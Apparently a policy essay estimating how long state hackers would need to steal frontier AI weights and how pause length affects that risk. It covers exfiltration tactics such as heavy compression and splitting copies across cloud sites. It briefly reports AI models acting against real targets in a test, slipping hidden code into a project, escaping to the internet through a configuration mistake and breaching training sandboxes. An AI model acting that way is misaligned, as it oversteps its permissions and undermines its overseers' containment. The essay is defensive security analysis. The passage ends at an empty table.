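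Anthropic has said little since then about how tight its limits are. In February 2026 it no longer called them preliminary, but claimed only that they made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discusses redacted caveats, which may include exceptions to the limits. Anthropic has not published a figure in gigabytes per day, which would also help attackers.

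The strictest limit is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to move its weights to one. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to find out how much productivity its staff would lose, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

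As long as a model serves customers, its developer can't stop data from leaving. In Brown and colleagues' example, 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, about three terabytes in total. That is almost as much data as the weights, so a cap on total traffic would do little unless the developer also checked what was leaving.

The developer could lower the cap by shrinking the answers. Earlier methods that use a language model to compress text could reduce it to about 10% of its original size. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a study by five researchers including two from Anthropic, reached about 3% by having the model write a shorter answer and then compressing that. The three terabytes would shrink to 300 gigabytes with the earlier methods and 90 with the newer one. A cap of 90 gigabytes a day would make a theft take about 33 times as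 long as a cap of three terabytes, but a thief who could use all of that traffic would still need only 11 days to steal a terabyte.

Inspecting outgoing traffic makes a much larger difference. Brown and colleagues assume that the developer does this, so a thief can hide data in only a small share of the traffic. On their figures, the thief can extract at most 0.6 gigabytes a day from a service that sends only text, and needs more than 16 years to copy 3.6 terabytes. If each customer also receives one image a day, the thief needs about 118 days. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which should make it harder to hide other data in those answers.

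### Why copying could go faster

A thief doesn't need a perfect copy. Brown and colleagues compressed the weights of small open models far more than developers normally do, then repaired the damage with additional training. A thief could do this training on their own computers after the theft. Compressing the weights 32-fold would cut the 16 years in their example to about 188 days, and the 118 days to four.

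It is unclear whether a leading model would still work well after such heavy compression. A test model with 1.5 billion parameters was cut from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, and its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with 7 billion parameters, cut to about 1.5 bits, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on a test where guessing gives about 25%. It had also received much less repair training, which may explain part of the drop. The claim that 100-fold compression is possible comes from a larger model. The researchers measured how closely its compressed numbers matched the originals but did not fully test the model.

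If a trillion-parameter model remained useful at one bit per parameter, its weights would take up 125 gigabytes, and a thief limited to 10 gigabytes a day could steal them in less than two weeks. A state with plenty of computing power might accept a damaged copy and repair it. However, the thief would have to run the compression on the developer's own machines, where someone might notice. Developers can't do much to make the weights harder to compress. When Brown and colleagues tried, they gained only 3 to 10%.

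A limit also has to apply everywhere the weights are stored. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so the weights are presumably in several companies' data centres. An intruder who took different parts of a one-terabyte model from three places, at 10 gigabytes a day each, would need 33 days instead of 100. A single cap on the total would prevent this, but the companies would have to coordinate it.

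Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive. A state would need to recruit an employee or break into a data centre to do this, and the preparations might take longer than copying the weights over the network. Anthropic added physical security to its goals in October 2026 because it is building more data centres of its own.

### Training methods are much easier to steal

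Some of a developer's most valuable secrets are tiny, including techniques and design knowledge that make AI models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), discusses these secrets. Between 2012 and 2023, advances in such techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Learning a year's worth of a rival's methods could therefore be worth almost as much as tripling one's computing power.

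According to Thiergart, a secret training method can be just a couple of lines of code. Even a one-megabyte document would get through a limit of one gigabyte a day in less than a minute and a half. The barriers around the weights don't help much either, because knowledge of training methods is also in code, documents, chat messages and employees' heads. The hacker who broke into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 could read about the company's technology without reaching its models. Hackers may therefore be able to steal training methods soon after they get a foothold.

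Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways methods can leak. The experts they consulted thought that spying through people would be highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. The main defence they describe is compartmentalisation, giving each employee only part of the information. At the highest security levels, it would extend to restricting researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to harm productivity more than protecting weights does.

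An intruder who never reaches the weights can still do serious damage by stealing methods, though the thief would still need the data and computing power to train a model. A developer that measures its security only by whether the weights are safe would miss this damage.

### Whether AI speeds up the theft

Mandiant did not attribute the breaches it investigated in 2025 to AI. But in November that year, Anthropic reported that a state-linked group had used AI to automate much of an intrusion. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said AI lets attackers work faster at every stage.

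Britain's official assessments changed quickly in autumn 2026. At the start of November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was uncovering far more software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than those by people without AI, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks gave the intruders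 a foothold for later use.

The tools also produce a lot of activity that defenders can detect. Using one would risk exposing an intruder who has stayed hidden for a year by moving slowly. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

A test in July 2026 gives an idea of how fast and how clumsy AI hackers can be. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times over four days, using models that included Anthropic's Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the models acted against real targets on the internet in ten runs. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip hidden code into an open-source project, the same general type of attack as the one on SolarWinds' customers, but it had picked the wrong project.

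AI can shorten the time an intruder spends reading, searching and testing before reaching the weights, but it can't speed up the transfer of a terabyte through a narrow connection. Suppose reaching the weights takes 90 days without AI and 9 with it. If copying them takes one day, AI cuts the total from 91 days to 10. If a limit on outgoing data makes copying take 100 days, AI cuts the total only from 190 days to 109. Limits on outgoing data therefore become more important as AI-assisted hacking improves.

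### A range for the time to theft

The table combines the estimates for an uncompressed one-terabyte model. The three months in the middle row is a guess between the two extremes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Getting to the weights | Copying | Time to theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | 1 week | 1 day | About 8 days |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 3 months | 100 days | About 6 months |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 9 months | 1,000 days | About 3.5 years |

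It seems most plausible that a skilled state group would need a few weeks to a year to get from a foothold to stolen weights at a developer with controls like Anthropic's. The lower end assumes that the limits on outgoing data have gaps or that the weights compress well. The upper end assumes nine months of careful preparation and about 100 days of copying. If the limits are as tight as one gigabyte a day and have no gaps, most intruders would be found before they finished.

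These times are counted from first access. An intruder who got in a year ago may already have found the right accounts and machines. Copying the weights would then be the only step left, and it could take anywhere from hours to years. No observed theft of model weights by a state confirms any of these figures.

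## How the length of a pause changes the chance of theft

An intruder who is already inside a developer's network has little time to steal the weights during a six-week pause, but plenty during a two-year pause unless defenders find them first. Extending the pause beyond two years makes little difference to that intruder's chances, and new intruders become the main danger. But intruders can also steal from a developer that never pauses, so only part of this risk comes from the pause.

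### How long the proposed pauses are

Company pauses currently last weeks. Amodei may extend Anthropic's six-week training delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

The AI Futures Project considers this far too short. In its reply to Amodei on 1 December 2026, Lifland argues that making the risks from AI very small would take "many years" of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) safe. The US lead over China is much shorter, so a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement. Lifland estimates the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues.

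Lifland suspects that Amodei thinks a slowdown in the United States alone could make the risks very small. Amodei doesn't say so, and in an earlier essay he asked the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Under this plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Nobody could know at the start whether the pause would last months or a decade.

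Other proposals fall in between. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers wait perhaps nine months before using a new model for AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers use at most 15% of their computing power to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year, which they think is probably not enough. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt expects two to nine months for safety work if a leading company acts alone, one to three years if the US government secures the time, and ten years with strong international cooperation. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

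Not all of these are strictly pauses, but each would delay better models or hold back a finished one. The table shows the chance that an intruder who is inside on the first day is still hidden at the end, assuming the chance of detection is the same every day. The first column of results uses the 393-day average from the BRICKSTORM cases. The second uses five years, which is pessimistic because Volt Typhoon is known to have kept access that long at only some of its victims.

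| Proposal | Length | Still hidden (393-day average) | Still hidden (five-year average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period that Anthropic is testing | 14 days | 97% | 99% |
| Anthropic's training delay | 6 weeks | 90% | 98% |
| Longest initial waiting period Amodei suggests | 90 days | 80% | 95% |
| Waiting period suggested by Lifland and colleagues | 9 months | 50% | 86% |
| Delay expected from Larsen and Dean's cap | 1 year | 40% | 82% |
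| Upper end of Greenblatt's government plan | 3 years | 6% | 55% |
| Delay in the *AI 2040* scenario | 10 years | Below 0.1% | 14% |

### A race between theft and detection

Staying hidden is only half of what a thief needs. On any given day, the intruder may finish stealing the weights or defenders may find them, and whichever happens first ends the race. A simple model assumes that both daily chances stay the same throughout and that defenders evict the intruder as soon as they find them. If the mean time to theft is M days, the mean time to detection is D days and the pause lasts T days, the chance of theft during the pause is

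(1/M) / (1/M + 1/D) × (1 − exp(−(1/M + 1/D) × T)).

The first part is the chance that theft comes before detection, however long that takes. The second part is the chance that at least one of the two happens within the pause. If M is 300 and D is 393, the first part is 57% and, for a 180-day pause, the second is 65%. Multiplying them gives a 37% chance that theft happens during the pause and before detection.

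Nobody has measured M, so 300 days is an assumption. Values from a few weeks to a year seem plausible for a skilled state group, and 300 days is towards the slow end of that range. The smallest value of D in the table, 176 days, is the mean that corresponds to Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage.

| Mean time to detection | 42-day pause | 180-day pause | 730-day pause | Pause without end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
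| 176 days | 12% | 30% | 37% | 37% |
| 393 days | 12% | 37% | 56% | 57% |
| 1,825 days | 13% | 43% | 81% | 86% |

In a six-week pause, the chance of theft depends almost entirely on how fast intruders work, because defenders have only about a one-in-five chance of finding one within 42 days, even when the mean time to detection is 176 days. In a two-year pause, the speed of detection matters more than any other factor in the table. The chance of theft is 37% with the fastest detection and 81% with the slowest.

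The risk from a single intruder also levels off, because the intruder eventually either steals the weights or is found. With a mean time to detection of 393 days, half of the total risk falls in the first 118 days. Extending the pause from two years to ten adds less than one percentage point to the risk, or about five points with the slowest detection.

An intruder who is already inside on the first day of the pause is more likely than the average intruder to stay a long time, so the two slower rows are probably the better guide for that case.

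### New intruders during a long pause

Over ten years, other hackers will have time to get in. The next table adds them to the row with a 393-day mean time to detection. It assumes that a new state intruder gets in once every five years on average (an invented rate), then works as fast and stays as well hidden as the first.

| Who steals the weights | 42 days | 180 days | 2 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
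| The intruder inside on the first day | 12% | 37% | 56% | 57% |
| At least one later intruder | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 66% |

After nearly eight years, later intruders become the larger danger. But the first row assumes that someone is already inside when the pause begins. If the chance of that is only 20%, the risk from the first intruder levels off at about 11%, and the risk from later ones overtakes it after about 18 months.

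In a pause of a few months, the main concern is hackers who are already inside the network when the pause starts. Worries about a long pause usually start with these hackers too, but over a decade, how often new ones get in matters more. Finding everyone who was inside on the first day would then remove only a small part of the risk of theft.

### Stages, copying limits and several intruders

The model treats theft as equally likely every day, including the first, but real theft happens in stages. If finding the right accounts, reaching the weights and copying them each take 100 days on average, the mean time to theft is still 300 days, but an intruder who starts from nothing is very unlikely to finish in six weeks.

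| Intruder's progress on the first day | 42 days | 180 days | 730 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft equally likely every day | 12% | 37% | 56% |
| Three stages, none complete | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| Three stages, only copying left | 33% | 71% | 80% |

All three rows use a mean time to detection of 393 days. If the intruder has only just got in, short pauses are much safer than the simple model implies, but a two-year pause is almost as dangerous as the model implies. If the intruder has only the copying left to do, the risk of theft in a six-week pause is 33%. In a short pause, the risk therefore depends far more on the intruder's progress than on the speed of detection.

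Limits on outgoing data can make the chance of theft rise more abruptly with the length of a pause. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day and no gaps, copying a terabyte takes 100 days, so an intruder who starts on the first day of a six-week pause can't finish before it ends. At one gigabyte a day, copying takes 1,000 days, which is longer than a two-year pause but well within a ten-year one. The chance of staying hidden that long is only 8% if the mean time to detection is 393 days, but 58% if the mean is five years.

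The assumed mean time to theft of 300 days also has a large effect on the results. If it were 30 days, and the mean time to detection were still 393 days, the chance of theft would be 72% in a six-week pause and 93% in a two-year one. If the mean time to theft were three and a half years, those chances would be 3% and 21%. M is so uncertain that no single figure in these tables is a reliable forecast.

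There may also be several intruders, since more than one state wants leading models. With three independent intruders on the first day, the simple model gives a 33% chance that at least one steals the weights within six weeks and a 91% chance within two years. These figures are probably too high, because a developer that found one intruder would search its whole network and might find the others. If there is instead only a 20% chance that a single intruder is inside, the chance of theft is about 2% within six weeks and 11% within two years.

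### Compared with a developer that keeps training

These figures give the total chance of theft during a pause, including theft that would have happened without one. If M and D are the same at a developer that keeps training, an intruder there also has a 56% chance of stealing a model within two years. A pause raises the chance of theft only if it speeds up theft, slows detection or attracts more intruders.

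For the same reason, the low figure for a six-week pause is less reassuring than it looks. It is low mainly because it only counts thefts within those 42 days. With a mean time to detection of 393 days, there is a 78% chance that when the pause ends, the intruder is still inside and has not yet stolen anything, and they could still do so after training resumes.

The danger of theft could be serious even without a pause. Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which American and Chinese developers race each other. The forecast has China stealing the most advanced American model in early 2027. Dean also polled security professionals at workshops and found strong agreement that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030.

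#### What continued training gives a thief

An intruder who stays hidden at a developer that keeps training can get access to each newer model. With a mean time to detection of 393 days, an intruder who is inside today has a 40% chance of still being hidden in a year and a 16% chance in two years. By then the developer's network holds models one or two years more advanced. At a developer that has paused training, the intruder still has access only to the models that were there on the first day.

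Lifland and colleagues use this to argue for slowing down even without China's agreement. If American companies had less capable models and worse training methods, Chinese companies would have less to steal or distil from. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of research notes on the same group's scenario, describes an extreme case in which American security is bad and Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked models and methods. Slowing down early would then be "basically free", because China would slow down too.

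A thief's gain can be measured in months of progress. The next calculation uses an American lead of nine months, the middle of Amodei's range of 6 to 12. It uses the simple model with a mean time to detection of 393 days, includes only the first theft within two years, and scores a failed attempt as zero.

| What happens after the first day | Lead over time | Thief's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps training | Stays at 9 months | 5.0 months |
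| Only the United States pauses | Shrinks to zero in 9 months | 2.6 months |
| Everyone pauses | Stays at 9 months | 5.0 months |

A one-sided pause roughly halves what the thief can expect to gain, because China may have nearly caught up with the stolen model. The United States loses its lead anyway, but theft becomes a smaller part of the problem as the pause goes on.

If Chinese companies depend heavily on American models, they will catch up more slowly once no new ones appear. If they catch up half as fast, the thief's average gain in a one-sided pause rises from 2.6 months to 3.6. The same dependence that limits what the United States loses by slowing down also keeps the existing weights worth stealing for longer.

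In a worldwide halt, the average gain from a first theft is the same as if everyone kept training. The intruder couldn't go on to steal better models, but a stolen advantage would last longer because the victim couldn't restore its lead by training something better. A state that planned to break the agreement could use the stolen model to start its secret research from a stronger position.

#### What a pause can add

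A pause can make slow theft worthwhile. A model that took 1,000 days to copy would normally be badly out of date, but during a worldwide pause it could still be among the best in the world. Tight limits on outgoing data would then have to prevent the theft rather than just delay it.

Withholding a finished model also gives states a reason to steal it that they wouldn't have if it were on sale. When Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos, Lohn (2026) argued in *Andrew Lohn Testimony* that China couldn't try the model as a customer, so it would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Lohn added that the companies held information about thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which made them even more attractive targets. The first argument applies to a model held back from release, but not to a pause in training that leaves all existing models on sale.

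The rules of a pause may also affect the time to theft. Lifland and colleagues propose a temporary pause, which could be enforced by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. In an example from Larsen and Dean's milder proposal, the share spent on customers rises from 19% to 51%. Either change would probably put copies of the weights on more machines and increase the outgoing data in which a thief could hide. But fewer researchers would need direct access to the weights, so the net effect could be to speed up theft or to delay it.

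An international agreement might also require developers to reveal much more about what they are doing. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. Spies would have less reason to steal training methods that were already public. But the weights would be one of the few secrets left, and they would be easier for a thief to use if the model's architecture were public too.

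In a very long halt, deleting the weights of models that nobody is allowed to run wouldn't be enough to rule out theft, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI. Developers train a leading model with many copies of its weights on different machines and save numerous intermediate versions, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that all of them are gone. The developer might also keep a copy on purpose. If someone had trained a catastrophically dangerous model before the halt, inspectors would still have to watch for theft and check that nobody was running it.

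Those checks could make theft less rewarding, because a state that had stolen the model would need to run it on computers hidden from inspectors, which might be difficult at a large scale. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests creating another obstacle by developing models that run only on particular hardware, so that leaked weights would be hard to use elsewhere.

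### Security over a period of time

A developer that can stop a thief for two months may be unable to stop the same thief for two years, so claims about security mean little unless they specify a length of time. Dean adds a time limit to RAND's security levels, so that a developer reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of defeating attackers of the corresponding class who are trying to steal the weights in under two months.

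Whether a limit on outgoing data prevents theft depends on how long the thief has. To copy a one-terabyte model in 60 days, a thief has to move almost 17 gigabytes a day. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day would prevent that over the network, so the developer could pass Dean's two-month test. But a thief with 100 days could still copy the whole model under that limit.

One participant in an online discussion about security for advanced AI used a more demanding definition, calling security "state-proof" if a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. The participant thought this roughly matched RAND's SL5. Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that nobody could achieve it, at first taking "top-priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's most important goals of any kind. After the first participant explained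 that it meant one of the year's three most important hacking operations, the critic still thought it unreasonable to expect such protection for a file in use. The critic also doubted that companies would ever accept the necessary isolation and control over suppliers, because these would more or less shut them down.

The objection is strongest for pauses that keep existing models in service, which are the kind developers are most likely to adopt. It is weaker when the weights are in storage, although a spy might still bribe a guard or find a forgotten copy.

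Meeting the two-year standard would give a developer much less protection over a decade. If the risk per year stays the same, an 80% chance of resisting theft for two years becomes 0.8⁵, or 33%, over ten years. A 90% chance becomes 0.9⁵, or 59%. The table shows the same calculation for Dean's standard.

| Standard met | Chance of no theft in 6 weeks | In 2 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for two months | 97% | 54% | 5% |
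| 80% for two years | 99% | 80% | 33% |
| 90% for two years | 99% | 90% | 59% |

The first row is only a rough guide, because someone who can't finish a theft in two months may manage it in four. The yearly risk, assumed here to be constant, could also rise if attackers get better tools or fall if defenders strengthen the network.

The 10% chance of failure may mostly reflect doubt about whether the defences work at all. In the extreme case, one developer in ten has a fatal weakness that a state would find within two years, and the other nine have none. The chance of lasting ten years would then still be 90%. If neither side improves much, the real chance is probably between 59% and 90%, because a network that has resisted serious attacks for two years is more likely than average to be strong.

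To have a 90% chance of getting through a ten-year pause without a theft, a developer would have to keep the average risk to about 1% a year. The state-proof standard allows a risk of between 5% and 11% a year.

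## Whether a pause gives defenders time to find and remove intruders

A pause gives defenders useful time if it lasts many months and the developer spends it on security. Six weeks is enough to close some of the routes out of the developer's network, but not to search thoroughly for a patient intruder or build protection that would stop a leading state.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did with their pauses

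Anthropic's delay is the clearest case, because security was one of its two main purposes. The company had planned to begin pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model in November 2026, but will now begin in January at the earliest. Amodei says in the passage StanislavKrym reproduces that the time is primarily for improving the new model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights.

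The weights of that model don't exist yet, so the delay lets Anthropic strengthen its defences before there is anything new to steal. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay, nor any "credible concern that such an incident had occurred". This doesn't rule out an intruder that Anthropic hasn't detected.

The six weeks have to serve both purposes. Rojas reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to other projects, including alignment. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post called better weight security long overdue. Another wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and need its computers for the later stages of their training.

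Anthropic had already made a concentrated security effort that spring, without a general pause. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in early April the company put security hardening ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. It gave fewer accounts permanent access to systems with model weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and retired old configurations. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

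That took two or three months. In August, Anthropic still said it couldn't stop the best state hackers, and in November it wanted more time. Another six weeks will probably bring more partial improvement. The published results of the spring effort don't include a search for intruders already inside, although Anthropic may have done one without announcing it.

Other pauses in 2026 were mainly about the companies' own models. Anthropic paused some training that summer to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments where it tests models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says it removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back permanent access rights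 and worked on collecting better security logs. Those steps would hinder a human intruder too. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that he wanted companies to use such time for "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing".

In September OpenAI paused training again, after a research model exploited a configuration mistake to gain limited internet access. When training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI barred its most advanced models from internet access during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The rule was still in force in November, when the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*.

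OpenAI introduced the rule to contain its models, but the rule also removes a direct route for copying weights out. It doesn't cover the systems that serve customers, and the barrier it creates is imperfect. *Securing our frontier model training environment* says OpenAI had its strongest models attack the barrier, and they found new paths to the internet. Three weeks after training had resumed, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

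### What a developer can do while it isn't racing

OpenAI says its hardening caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already paused loses less from such interruptions.

Defenders can begin with their edge devices and other unmonitored appliances. They would list them all, compare the software on each with a clean copy from the manufacturer, and replace any device they couldn't check. Taking a device out of service may stop everything that depends on it, but that is easier to tolerate when no large training run is under way.

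A system is also easier to check when it has stopped changing. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to the environments in which its models practise tasks, because staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them. During the month-long freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems. Some flawed environments still got through, sometimes because reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Searching a network for intruders is harder because intruders try to hide.

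Longer log retention helps more as a pause goes on. Logs that a developer starts keeping on the first day can't show how an earlier intruder got in, but they record what the intruder does next. After two years, they would cover the full length of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion. An intruder also couldn't hide its earlier activity by staying inactive until the records expired, as the hackers at F5 reportedly did.

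A longer watch also gives defenders more chances to spot an intruder who rarely visits. An intruder who visited for four hours every three months, as in the earlier example based on Volt Typhoon, would have a 46% chance of appearing during a six-week watch, but would visit about eight times in two years.

A pause also makes it easier to replace every password, key and certificate. The developer has to close the intruder's other routes first, or the intruder can steal the new credentials too. Volt Typhoon, for example, repeatedly stole password lists. Rebuilding systems from scratch can remove even an intruder nobody has found. The rebuild has to include the machines that turn source code into finished programs, because the SolarWinds hackers inserted their back door there.

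Finally, the developer can reduce the places where a thief could find the weights. A company that isn't training needs fewer intermediate versions of its models and fewer engineers with access to them. It can also limit who uses a new model. CyberScoop reports that Amodei says Anthropic recently did this with one of its frontier models while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

#### Why the weights may have to stay in use

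Taking weights offline is the most effective of these measures, but the main reason for pausing is to let researchers learn to make AI safe, and they need the models to do that. During its summer slowdown, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first, so the models were among the first things to come back into use.

Some of this research needs only the model's answers, so the kind of interface that RAND suggests would be enough. Other research needs the weights themselves, such as studying a model's internal calculations or retraining it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would allow this only inside "weight enclaves", small isolated networks that run nothing but tested and approved code. Researchers couldn't write and try out code interactively there, as they normally do. Safety research would be slower under the strictest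 security, so a pause might have to last longer to produce the same results.

Still, such enclaves are more practical during a pause than during ordinary business, because a developer that isn't training a new model doesn't have to move huge amounts of data between sites. The developer could also take stored weights that even safety researchers don't need offline within days.

### How long stronger security takes to build

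The researchers who developed RAND's security levels think protection against the most capable states is years away, even if the United States made it a priority. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, they propose a national security sprint lasting two to three years, which the White House would coordinate across defence, intelligence and science agencies. The government would help companies check their software, vet employees and develop more secure chips. It would also pay tens of billions of dollars for highly secure data centres.

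Some argue that AI companies won't do enough about security on their own, because a company that spends heavily on it falls behind competitors that don't. A pause by all the leading companies would weaken this argument, but a pause by only one would not.

The SL5 standard has a similar timetable. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI developers, published a first draft in March 2026 and updated it in June. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029, and to need no more than six months to activate it once they decide to. The March draft focuses on measures with long lead times. Secure buildings need walls that block radio signals and doors that let one person through at a time. Chip makers need years to add the required security features, and a developer has to approach them while they are still designing the chips.

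One planned measure is aimed at an intruder who is already inside. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that a thief can't copy the weights out even if every other defence has failed. Transfers too large for that limit would have to leave on encrypted drives.

The dates are targets rather than forecasts. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government powers, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a leading state. They also want developers to screen incoming data for material designed to manipulate AI models, but they say the best current methods don't work against sophisticated attackers.

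By these timetables, a six-week pause is long enough to tighten access rules and limits on outgoing traffic, and to start a search. Six months might be enough to replace the passwords, rebuild the most important systems and search most of the network, judging by what Anthropic achieved in two or three months. Six months is not enough to reach SL5 unless the buildings and hardware are ready when the pause starts. A two-year pause starting in December 2026 would end in December 2028, near the start of the task force's target period, and would match the short end of the proposed sprint's length.

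A developer could therefore get much more security out of a six-month pause in 2029 than out of one today, if it prepared in the meantime. The IFP essay suggests a stopgap of first building small secure facilities that can run models but not pretrain them. A paused developer could put its most dangerous finished model in one while the full-scale data centres were still under construction.

A pause with a fixed end date may end before the security work is finished. In its spring effort, Anthropic instead gave each team security targets to meet before it could return to its previous work. Amodei has called for rules that would block the training or use of models above certain capability levels until safety and security had improved to match, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Under such a rule, a company would have a strong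 reason to finish the security work quickly, but also to argue that it was finished, so someone outside the company would have to check.

#### What faster hardening is worth

The simple model of a race between theft and detection can show how much a pause would help if it let a developer strengthen its defences sooner. Suppose an intruder is inside on the first day, and the mean time to theft is 300 days and to detection 393 days. New measures then cut the mean time to detection to 100 days and, by limiting outgoing data more tightly, raise the mean time to theft to 1,200 days. Both effect sizes are invented.

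| When the new measures take effect | Theft within 42 days | Within 180 days | Within 730 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12% | 37% | 56% |
| After 180 days | 12% | 37% | 40% |
| After 90 days | 12% | 26% | 28% |
| On the first day | 3% | 7% | 8% |

If a developer that kept training needed 180 days to install the measures and a paused developer needed 90, the pause would reduce the two-year chance of theft from 40% to 28%. It would make no difference in the first six weeks, because neither developer would have finished. Work done during a short pause could still reduce the risk later, because the defences stay in place when training resumes.

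Most of the remaining 28% comes from the first 90 days, when the old defences are still in place. A developer should therefore start with whatever slows copying soonest, and do as much as it can before the pause begins. It might also start searching before it announces anything, because an intruder who reads that the company is about to improve its security has a reason to copy the weights at once or hide more carefully.

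### Whether defenders can get an intruder out

Defenders may need much longer to evict intruders after detecting them, but the table is based on the assumption that detection ends the danger. In 2024, Microsoft had trouble evicting Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service and blames for the SolarWinds attack.

In late November 2023, the group guessed the password of an old test account that didn't require a second proof of identity. From there it got into the email of senior Microsoft executives and of staff in the security and legal departments. It first looked for what Microsoft knew about the group. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, after about seven weeks, and announced it a week later.

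On 8 March, eight weeks after the detection, Microsoft said the attack was still going on. The hackers were using passwords and other secrets from the stolen emails to try to get back in, and had reached some of the company's source code and internal systems. Some of their password guessing had increased as much as tenfold between January and February. In April, CISA ordered US government agencies to find and replace any login details that the hackers might have read in the agencies' emails with Microsoft.

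Microsoft may have closed the original route in January, but a thief who has read a company's emails can know about many others, and the company has to find and replace every secret in those emails. If Anthropic had detected a similar intruder on the first day of its six-week delay, it might still have been fighting them when the delay ended. Still, a pause gives a company time to look for leftovers like old test accounts, which fast-growing companies tend to forget.

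VerdantBamboo also returned after its victim's first clean-up. The hackers behind BRICKSTORM planted a dormant program during an investigation, and a six-week pause could begin and end before a program like that contacted its operators.

If a third of evictions failed and left the intruder as well hidden as before, removing an intruder for good would take 1.5 times as long on average. In the simple model, without the new measures, the chance of theft within two years would rise from 56% to 65%.

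Some evictions seem to work. T-Mobile and the Littleton utility removed their intruders, and there are no public reports that the intruders came back. The published cases probably make eviction look harder than it is, because a company that removes an intruder on the first attempt rarely writes about it.

A developer can avoid having to prove that its old network is free of intruders by building a new one for the weights. But an intruder could get into the new network through a program, a piece of equipment or a stolen employee login that the developer carries over. Building the new network without copying anything unchecked from the old one takes longer, which is another reason a long pause helps defenders more than a short one.

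### Why a search that finds nothing is not proof

A search can miss an intruder because the logs have expired, the intruder was inactive during the search, or nobody checked the right device. A clean result is stronger evidence that a developer's network is free of intruders if the search was likely to catch any that were there.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an intruder is inside, and each search finds half of the intruders it can reach. The second column is for searches that can reach every hiding place. The third is for the case where 30% of intruders would be somewhere the searches never cover, such as on a supplier's network.

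| Searches that found nothing | Chance of an intruder if every place can be searched | Chance if 30% of intruders are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
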